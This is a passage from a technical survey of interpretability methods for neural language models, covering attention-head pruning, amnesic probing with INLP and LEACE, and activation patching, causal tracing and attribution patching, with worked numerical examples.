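$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that it could not compensate for the missing heads. From English to Russian, the model lost only 0.15 BLEU with 38 of the 48 encoder heads removed. BLEU scores translations from 0 to 100 by how closely they match human ones. On subtitles, the model needed only four encoder heads to stay within 0.25 points of its full score. Pruning removed the specialised heads last, and with 17 heads left the encoder still had all the functions they had identified.

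Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from trained models without retraining them. In an English–French translation model, they set the output of each of the 96 encoder heads to zero, one at a time. Only 8 of these removals changed BLEU significantly, and half of those raised it. Most layers still worked with a single head, but reducing the last encoder-decoder attention layer to its best head lowered BLEU by 13.6 points from a baseline of 36.

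They also removed heads cumulatively from the whole model. They gave each head a switch $\xi_h$, equal to 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and ranked heads by how sensitive the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to the switch:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT 40%, starting with the lowest-ranked, before performance dropped sharply. More than 90% of encoder heads had seemed dispensable when removed one at a time, but the model could not lose nearly that many at once.

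Retraining probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. When Michel and colleagues kept a fifth of the encoder heads, BLEU fell from 36 to about 30. Voita and colleagues also kept about a fifth and lost almost no BLEU, but their remaining heads could adapt during retraining, and some positional heads began to track syntax as well. Their result shows that an encoder can learn to work with ten heads, but the other 38 may have been useful before pruning.

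### Why a removable head may still do something

Suppose two heads both copy information about "Dallas" to the final token, and one copy is enough for the model to answer "Austin". Removing one head doesn't change the answer, but removing both makes it wrong. Researchers who remove one head at a time would therefore list both as dispensable. Michel and colleagues were careful to call most heads "redundant given the rest of the model". Later components can also make up for a missing head, which researchers call self-repair.

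An average score can also hide an effect. In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), removing the six heads that contributed most to a classifier's correct positive answers lowered F1 by 0.014, but the classifier found 257 fewer of the positive cases. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) compared deleting heads with replacing them by programs written to imitate them. In GPT-2, the benchmark results were nearly the same for both until about half the heads had been deleted or replaced, so up to that point the benchmarks could not show whether the programs reproduced what the heads did.

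A head may also matter only for some inputs. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose which heads to switch off separately for each input. Across 14 language models, they could switch off 12% of heads on average and keep accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, within 1% of the original.

### Why a clear attention pattern may not matter

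Attention weights must sum to one, so when a head has no useful input it must still attend to something, often the first token. The head's output also depends on the vectors it copies, and if these are close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, however striking its attention pattern. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used attention to the first token to identify idle heads, they could switch off only 4.6% of heads on average. They reached 12% with other measures, most often the size of the head's output, although first-token attention did slightly better in three of the 14 models.

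Even when a head's attention pattern suits the task, it can be a poor guide to whether the model needs that head. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined two Pythia language models, focusing on heads that attended more to disambiguating words as the models got better at telling word senses apart. Removing these heads hurt the smaller model's performance throughout training, but by the end of training, removing them from the larger model did no more harm than removing the comparison heads.

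The rare-word head in the translation encoder, by contrast, spreads its attention widely, yet Voita and colleagues estimated that it contributed more to the output than any other head in its layer. Most of the other important heads did have concentrated attention, so concentration is a reasonable clue about which heads to examine. But attention shows only where a head reads from, so a researcher has to intervene on the head to learn how much it affects the output.

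Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, measured both for the same heads. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that predicts values in tables, and each layer has three heads that carry information between groups of columns. To measure how concentrated their attention was, they used normalised entropy, averaged over positions and examples:

$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{1}{\log F} \sum_{k=1}^{F} a_k \log a_k$$

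Here $F$ is the number of groups. The result is 0 if one group gets all the weight and 1 if every group gets the same. In one task the model had to predict $a \cdot b + c$ from the columns $a$, $b$ and $c$, which gave four groups. Two heads in the first layer both had an entropy of 0.22, about what a head would have if it put 94% of its weight on one group and split the rest evenly. Ablating one had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, the largest of any head in the model, while ablating the other had almost no effect. The same contrast appeared in a second task with 50 columns.

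Entropy doesn't measure which group a head attends to, so these two heads may have been attending to different columns. Gupta and colleagues conclude that concentrated attention is necessary for a large causal effect but not sufficient. Their experiment supports the claim that it isn't sufficient, but the rare-word head is a reason to doubt that it is necessary in general.

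## Erasing what a probe finds, 2020–2026

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property, such as tense or part of speech, by deleting it. This is harder than removing an attention head, whose output is a separate term in the residual stream. Information about tense or part of speech lies along certain directions in the activation, each a weighted combination of the activation's numbers. Researchers usually find these directions by training a probe.

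### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed the standard procedure for a different purpose. They wanted to stop classifiers from taking gender or race into account in decisions such as hiring. For a property with two values, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations. Its weights form a vector, which gives a direction $\hat{w}$ of length one.
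2. Subtract from every activation its component along that direction: $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$. The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every input, so the probe can only guess.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations. It often still beats chance, because several directions can each carry part of the property.
4. Remove the new direction too, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

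The vectors that a probe maps to zero make up its nullspace, so the method is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so removing it doesn't undo the earlier removals. If the property has $k$ values, the probe has $k$ rows of weights and each round can remove up to $k$ directions.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors. A linear classifier initially distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy, but after 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy fell to 49.3%. A classifier with one hidden layer still scored 85.0%, because INLP removes only the information a linear classifier can use.

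### Taking grammar away from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. They erased one property at a time from the last layer's activations and had BERT predict the word at each position. Before any erasure, BERT's accuracy was about 94%, because it could see the word in its input. Since any deletion may lower accuracy, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

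| Property erased | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Word prediction after erasure (%) | Word prediction after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
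| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy barely predicted the damage. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.09 in magnitude (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but phrase boundaries clearly show that a model doesn't always use what a probe can decode. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet erasing that information did no harm. BERT may have used it in earlier layers, since erasing it from some middle layers slightly lowered accuracy when the word was hidden from the model.

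Erasing part of speech caused the kind of errors one would expect. BERT's accuracy at predicting a hidden word fell from 78.0% to 4.3% for conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners (words like "the"), but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. In some sentences it predicted "rotate" instead of "and", or "say" instead of "of".

The drop in accuracy to 7.1% for dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical role, is much weaker evidence than it appears, because most of it could come from the amount deleted. INLP had removed all but 30 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random lowered accuracy to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the correct labels as extra input and retrained the layers above the deletion. Word prediction recovered for the other properties but reached only 73.8% for dependency labels, so the erasure had also removed other information.

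### Collateral damage

A more basic objection is that the probe may find the wrong directions. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) describe a classifier that receives two numbers, one encoding a person's profession and the other their gender, and predicts profession using only the first. If gender and profession are correlated in the data, a gender probe can put weight on the profession number even when the gender number alone would give it a perfect score. This happens because training favours a wide margin between the genders, and the profession number can widen it for the hardest cases. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the profession number and lowers the classifier's accuracy, so a researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used gender.

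Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of Elazar and colleagues' BERT experiments. With INLP, random deletion now reduced word-prediction accuracy more than erasing dependency labels did (to 4.7%, compared with 8.7%) and more than erasing the 45 part-of-speech tags did (to 4.9%, compared with 14.6%). By Elazar and colleagues' criterion, neither result is evidence that BERT used the erased property.

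They then tried two methods that delete far less. Mean projection, proposed in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), takes each class in turn and deletes the direction that separates its average activation from the average of all the others. For dependency labels that comes to 41 directions. *LEACE* (2023) derives an exact solution from a theorem: a linear classifier can do no better than ignore the activations if and only if every class has the same mean activation. For the usual loss functions, a linear classifier's average loss is at least as high as it would be on the class means alone, and identical means give it nothing to go on. LEACE equalises the means while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance:

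$$h' = h - M^{+} P\, M\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation, and $M$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and $M^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. In a test on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and a probe could still predict the tags better than chance.

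When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased dependency labels from BERT, word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% with mean projection and to 86.8% with LEACE. Random deletions of the same size lowered accuracy by less than half a point, and adding the correct labels back raised it above 96%. So BERT's predictions seem to depend on this information, but the effect is about 7 to 15 points. Most of the 87-point drop in the original experiment probably came from the other information that INLP deleted.

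Because LEACE changes so little, a researcher can apply it at every layer of a model. Erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting by word frequencies alone. A model that had lost only this information should still be able to predict from word frequencies, so even this erasure presumably disrupted something else.

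### Deleting a single direction

Many studies delete only the one direction that their probe found, without retraining the probe and repeating the deletion. They take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model relied on the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it did not. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the property. *Refit the Probe* checked this by training a new probe on the altered activations.

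The experiments used five kinds of small network, including a transformer, and three tasks: tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far (parity), tracking the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Four training runs for each combination produced 60 networks. After one deletion, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of them. For properties with more than two values, deleting all of the original probe's directions at once didn't remove the information either.

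A two-number activation is enough to show the problem. Suppose the property $y$ is either 1 or −1, the network stores it twice, and the probe happens to use only the first copy:

$$h = (y, y), \qquad \hat{w} = (1, 0), \qquad h' = (0, y)$$

The old probe now gets zero for every input, but a new one can decode $y$ perfectly from the second number. If the network's later layers use the first number, its accuracy collapses even though $y$ is still there. If they use the second, nothing changes, even though the network depends on $y$ completely. (A probe that weighted both numbers equally would have deleted both copies at once, so the outcome depends on which of several equally accurate probes the training happens to produce.)

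On the bracket task, deleting the probe's direction lowered the transformer's accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe did as well as the original. On the other two tasks, it lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Neither figure shows whether the network needed the property.

Researchers still delete a single direction to test whether it is necessary for a behaviour. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing one direction reduced the number of responses classed as derailed from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one half of the test items, and from 23 to 5 on the other half. Removing a random direction gave counts of 19 and 23. This is good evidence that the direction affects the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the deletion removed the information the direction carried, or that the model can't derail without that direction.

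A near-zero effect is even harder to interpret. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), deleting the direction that distinguished memorised text in one layer of Pythia-70M did not stop the model from reciting that text, and it lowered the average probability of a memorised token by at most 11%. The paper concludes that the direction a probe reads is separable from whatever produces the recitation. But the signal had partly returned two layers later, so the model may have used rebuilt information to recite the text.

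### Erasing the whole subspace

*Refit the Probe* went on to repeat the deletion with INLP, removing directions until no linear probe beat chance or until it reached a fixed limit. It measured the cost as a share of what the network had to lose:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

A drop of 1 means the network did no better than chance. For comparison, the study deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions.

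The most striking reversal came from two pretrained models fine-tuned on parity, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention. Deleting one direction had lowered relative accuracy by at most 3.6% in Pythia and 0.02% in Mamba, which seemed to suggest that neither model needed the property. Erasing the subspace lowered it by 0.71 in Pythia and 0.89 in Mamba, while erasing matched random subspaces lowered it by 0.024 and 0.013. Deleting one direction had so little effect on Mamba partly because its activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so the deletion barely changed them.

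Outside the bracket task, erasure lowered the small networks' performance by 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, while random deletion lowered it by at most 0.04. The exception was Mamba on parity, where the results varied widely between training runs. In one run, a new probe fell to chance after INLP had removed only 23 directions, but the network still solved the task perfectly well. This was the only case in which a completed erasure did not lower performance, and so the only good evidence that a network could do without a property that a probe had decoded from that layer.

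Comparison with random deletions matters most when the erasure is large. On the bracket task, INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in a layer only 128 wide, and deleting 100 random directions lowered the transformer's performance by 0.59. When both deletions were limited to 32 directions, performance fell by 0.83 for the probe's directions and 0.04 for random ones.

The pretrained results have weaknesses too. Across parity and brackets, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before INLP hit its limit of 256 directions, so the property was still partly decodable in most of them. *Refit the Probe* therefore treats the measured drops as lower bounds on the drops that complete erasure would cause. The measured drops also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

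The results could be read as lower bounds if the erasure damaged nothing else, but comparing it with erasing a random subspace can't establish that. The comparison controls for the number of directions deleted, but not for the information they carry. If a probe has picked up features that only accompany the property, as in Kumar and colleagues' example, deleting them will hurt performance more than random deletion does, whether or not the model uses the property. Giving the model the correct labels back is a more direct check, but it requires retraining, during which the model can adapt.

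### Where a property is readable and where deleting it hurts

The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the layer where the model does the computation. On the bracket task, *Refit the Probe* found that deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at a different layer. In Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, 11 (counting from 0), but deletion did the most damage at layer 7. In Mamba-130M, the probe reached 99.0% accuracy at layer 23, where deletion lowered performance by 0.7%, compared with 46.3% at layer 19. The gap was wider in the larger Pythia-410M, where the probe was most accurate at layer 22 and deletion did the most damage at layer 9.

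Each of these comparisons deleted only one direction, so they can show where the network is sensitive to that loss but can't establish where it depends on the property. The damage also varied widely between runs. But Elazar and colleagues had found a similar mismatch with full INLP. A probe could decode the 12 part-of-speech tags with more than 80% accuracy at every layer of BERT, but erasing them did the most harm at layer 11. When they erased the tags from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, so BERT had largely recovered the information by then.

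The erasure method can also change which layer appears to matter most. In the *LEACE* replication, erasing part of speech with INLP did the most damage to BERT at layer 6, while erasing it with LEACE did the most at layer 11. The replication attributes the effect of part of speech to layer 11, because INLP had removed hundreds of dimensions and its damage could therefore have had many causes.

### Nonlinear information and the alternative to erasure

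All of these methods guard only against linear classifiers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that nonlinear probes can still recover a property after INLP or LEACE. Suppose a number is −1 or 1 equally often in one class and always 0 in the other. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, but squaring the number separates the classes perfectly. A model's later layers are nonlinear and might do something equivalent, so the model may still be using the property even if its performance doesn't drop after the erasure.

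Blocking nonlinear classifiers is harder. Methods that block one kind often fail against another, and *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method could block them all without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could store a property in effectively encrypted form. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, present a method that aims to remove nonlinear traces gradually, and track how much useful information it loses. That loss is a serious problem for amnesic probing, which depends on leaving everything else intact.

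An intervention can also change a property's value instead of erasing it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs, using separately trained probes to check each intervention. They scored how completely each method made its intended change, from 0 to 1. In the final layer, INLP, which erases the property, scored 0.33, while a method that used the same kind of classifiers to push activations from singular to plural, or the reverse, scored 1.00. The second method disturbed the other property they measured, the number of a nearby noun, only slightly more than INLP did.

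Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is the idea of erasure itself. Changing "the boy with the keys locks the door" to "the boys with the keys lock the door" gives an ordinary sentence, whose activations show what the altered activations should resemble. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so nobody can say what BERT's activations should look like once the subject's number is erased.

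## Swapping activations between runs, 2020–2024

Canby and colleagues argued that when researchers erase a property from an activation, nobody can say what the result should look like. Activation patching avoids this problem because it takes the replacement from the same model's run on another real input.

### Three runs and a recovery score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". It takes three runs:

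1. In the clean run, the model reads the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher saves its activations. The correct answer, $r$, is "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt, whose answer, $r'$, is "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its counterpart from the clean run. The rest of the model then computes as usual.

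The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that every activation has a counterpart. To measure the result, the researcher subtracts the logit of "Rome" from the logit of "Paris" in each run. This logit difference, LD, gives a recovery score:

$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Then $R = (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75$, so the patch moved the logit difference three quarters of the way back to its clean value. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the logit difference, and a negative score means it pushed the model further towards "Rome".

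Repeating this for many activations produces a map. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes one for GPT-2 Small and the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the answer becomes "John". In the lower layers, patching the residual stream restored the clean answer only at the position of the changed name. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final token. These start and end positions were certain in advance, since the prompts differ only at that name and the model gives its answer at the final token. The experiment showed at which layers the information moved, and that it did not stop at any token in between. Nanda stresses that such a map shows where the information travels but does not show what the model computes from it.

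### Mediation, interchange and tracing

Several groups developed this procedure, starting from different ideas. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, adapted it from mediation analysis, a statistical method that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin may affect the disease too. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron or an attention head as the intermediate variable, the role aspirin plays in this example.

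Their example begins "The nurse said that". The model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a ratio of "he" to "she" of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. They then divided it in two ways:

- The direct effect is the change in the ratio when the prompt says "man" but the chosen component keeps the value it had for "nurse".
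- The indirect effect is the change when the prompt still says "nurse" but the component takes the value it has for "man". This is activation patching.

To study heads, they used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and patched the attention weights. In GPT-2 Small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them. Many heads reduced the effect, partly cancelling those that increased it, so ten well-chosen heads could match the total even though many of the other 134 also affected the result.

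Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used the same swap, which they called an interchange intervention, to test a hypothesis about what a network computes. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher believes that it first computes $x + y$, stores the sum at a place $L_1$, and then adds $z$. On the input (1, 2, 3) the network outputs 6. The researcher runs it on (4, 5, 6), copies the activation at $L_1$ into the first run, and predicts the result before looking:

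$$(4 + 5) + 3 = 12$$

If the network outputs 12, and the prediction also holds for every other pair of inputs, $L_1$ acts as the sum $x + y$. Geiger and colleagues then call the simple algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Their test is much stricter than an ordinary patching experiment, which measures only whether the output moves towards the clean answer.

Geiger and colleagues tested a BERT model that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The sentences came from a dataset built with a known algorithm, which compares the two sentences phrase by phrase. For each phrase, they swapped activations between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples, a million swaps for each place they tested, and looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap gave the predicted answer. For almost every phrase, they found such a group covering a significant number of examples. The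 groups were much smaller in an LSTM that did much worse on the task (46% accuracy against BERT's 88%). Because they chose groups in which every swap worked, the result supports the hypothesis only for the examples in those groups.

Probes trained on the same activations could decode the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every place tested, even after correcting for selectivity, but swaps worked at only a few of those places. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later theoretical paper, extends the swaps to variables that a network spreads over many neurons.

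In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method they called causal tracing to investigate where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They made the corrupted run from the same prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (here "The Space Needle"), scaled to three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. Then they restored one clean activation at a time and recorded how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

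Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Late layers at the final token also mattered, as expected just before the answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They then edited facts in one such MLP, although later work found that causal tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit.

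"Activation patching" now has a second meaning. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) evaluates four "activation patching methods" for making models refuse harmful requests. All four are steering methods. They add or rescale a vector that pushes the model towards refusal, and do not copy a matching activation from a second run. The paper's finding that such methods can also make a model refuse harmless requests is therefore about steering.

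### Denoising and noising

In the Eiffel Tower experiment, researchers copy a clean activation into a corrupted run, which is called denoising. Noising is the reverse, copying a corrupted activation into a clean run. Denoising tests whether the clean activation is enough to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is needed to keep the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that neither result implies the other.

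Suppose components A and B both feed into C, and C determines the answer. A and B are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. They form an AND gate if C needs both of them, and an OR gate if either is enough.

| How C combines A and B | Denoise A alone | Noise A alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND | No effect, because B is still off | Breaks the behaviour |
| OR | Restores the behaviour | No effect, because B is still on |

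Denoising alone misses both parts of an AND gate, and noising alone misses both parts of an OR gate, such as the two redundant heads that copy "Dallas" to the final token. Patching C works in every case.

Self-repair creates a partial OR gate, because a backup component becomes active only when the main one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components compensated for about 70% of an ablated component's contribution. The remaining 30% is usually large enough to detect, but the measured effect understates the component's normal contribution.

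A less obvious problem with denoising is that it can miss components the model needs. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", while denoising the head alone does nothing. The neuron still depends on the head, because its saved activation came from a clean run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Noising would reveal that both matter. To find out which component feeds into which, researchers use path patching, which limits a patch to a chosen route through the model.

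### What to put in a component's place

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input, which makes it a form of noising.

These can give quite different results. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference on every prompt, and adds 1 more if the prompt repeats a name. On a prompt with a repeated name it therefore contributes 3. If nothing else in the model reacts to the change, the three methods give:

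| Ablation | Substituted contribution | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 |
| Mean, if half the dataset repeats a name | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Resample, from a prompt with no repeated name | 2 | 1 |

Only resampling correctly measures how much the head does in response to a repeated name. Zero ablation also removes the constant 2, and the result of mean ablation depends on how many prompts in the dataset repeat a name.

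Zero has no special meaning for most components, and later layers may never have received it in training. An average activation can also be one the model never produces. If a head writes a vector for singular subjects and its opposite for plural ones, its average may be close to zero, even though the head never produces a value near zero for any sentence. A resampled activation is one the model does produce, though it can still conflict with the rest of the run. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend resampling over using zeros or averages because it tends to disturb the model less and lets researchers choose what to vary.

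As with the Dallas prompt, that choice limits which components the experiments can find. Changing the names in the John and Mary prompt to "Mary and John … Mary" changes the answer to "John", but that is still the second name mentioned, so the experiment can't detect components that track only the answer's position. If the names become "John and Mary … Mary" instead, the answer is the first name, so those components will show an effect.

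### How the set-up changes which components look important

Zhang and Nanda repeated earlier patching experiments with different corruptions and metrics. They compared adding noise to the subject, as Meng and colleagues had done, with replacing it with another real subject, for example swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. On 145 pairs of facts, the patching effect in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but hardly peaked with a replaced subject. Across their settings, noise made the peak two to five times higher. Meng and colleagues had found that their results held under different noise settings, but they had based their main results on noise.

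Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal processing as well as removing information. In the John and Mary task, some late heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Their average attention weight on that name was 0.58 on clean prompts. Adding noise split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), whereas replacing a name switched it to the other one. When Zhang and Nanda restored the earlier heads that guide this choice, the recovery score was 1.04 with replacement and 0.49 with noise. Noise also made one head in the first layer appear to hurt performance, although earlier work indicates that it helps.

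They don't dismiss all results from noise, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. But noise is hard to calibrate. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if the noise is slightly weaker than what Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer.

The metric affects where in the text the recall seems to happen. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of patching MLPs over all layers, and divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens:

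| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues used noise and probability. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens have the larger total effect.

Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 Small has two heads that lower the score of the correct name in the John and Mary task. After corruption, the probability of that name was only 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of 0.027, and one of the two heads missed the threshold. They found both heads when they used logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

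Meng and colleagues had also restored the MLPs of several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. For groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, restoring them together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high. The layers may do something jointly that none does alone, or restoring them together may stop corrupted information from entering between them. Either way, the effect can't be attributed to any single layer, and layers restored individually showed only a weak peak. I think the evidence supports a role for middle-layer MLPs in recalling facts, but much of the peak's apparent sharpness came from how Meng and colleagues measured it.

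Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise, measuring logit difference, and patching single layers before groups. They also suggest corrupting different tokens in turn. Most of their methods missed at least two of the three heads that copy the correct name when they changed the second "John", but almost every method identified all three when they changed the two names in the opening clause.

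Logit difference has its own weakness, because it can rise even when a patch restores nothing. In the worked example, the corrupted run had a logit difference of −1. A patch that only destroyed the model's ability to tell "Paris" from "Rome" would bring it to 0, for a recovery score of $(0 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.25$. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately and comparing several metrics. They also warn against measuring only whether the top answer is right, because many components usually contribute a little and the one that happens to change the top answer gets all the credit.

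They take a positive result to mean that an activation carries something that differs between the two prompts, and only for prompts like those tested. They suggest using prompts with small differences to search for components and a wide range of prompts to confirm a proposed circuit. A confirmed circuit may not be the smallest one that works.

### Attribution patching

Every patch needs its own run of the model. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Nanda proposed a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient:

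$$\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{LD}}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = a_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the activation $a$ starts to move, and the formula assumes this rate stays constant until $a$ reaches its clean value. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give estimates for every activation. Nanda puts the speed-up at about 30,000 times for all the heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. In Nanda's experience, the estimates are decent for small changes, such as patching one head's output, but bad for large ones, such as replacing the whole residual stream at a position.

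Attention is a common source of error in gradient estimates, because small changes in score barely affect attention weights near 0 or 1. If only one key changes, the weight on that token follows an S-shaped curve, $a = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the score relative to the other tokens. At $s = 7$ the weight is 0.999 and the slope is only 0.0009. A patch that lowers the score by 10 reduces the weight to 0.05, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.009, about a hundredth of the real change. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

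They also describe a failure that occurs when a component's effects nearly cancel. Suppose its direct effect on the output is 1.0 and its effect through later layers is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient estimates the second effect as −1.0, the estimated total is zero and the method misses the component. To address this, they block the gradient at one layer at a time and average the sizes of the estimates, so that the two effects don't always cancel. This needs a backward pass for every layer. They then check the highest-ranked components with real patches, which removes false positives, and patch random groups of the rest to estimate how much they may have missed.

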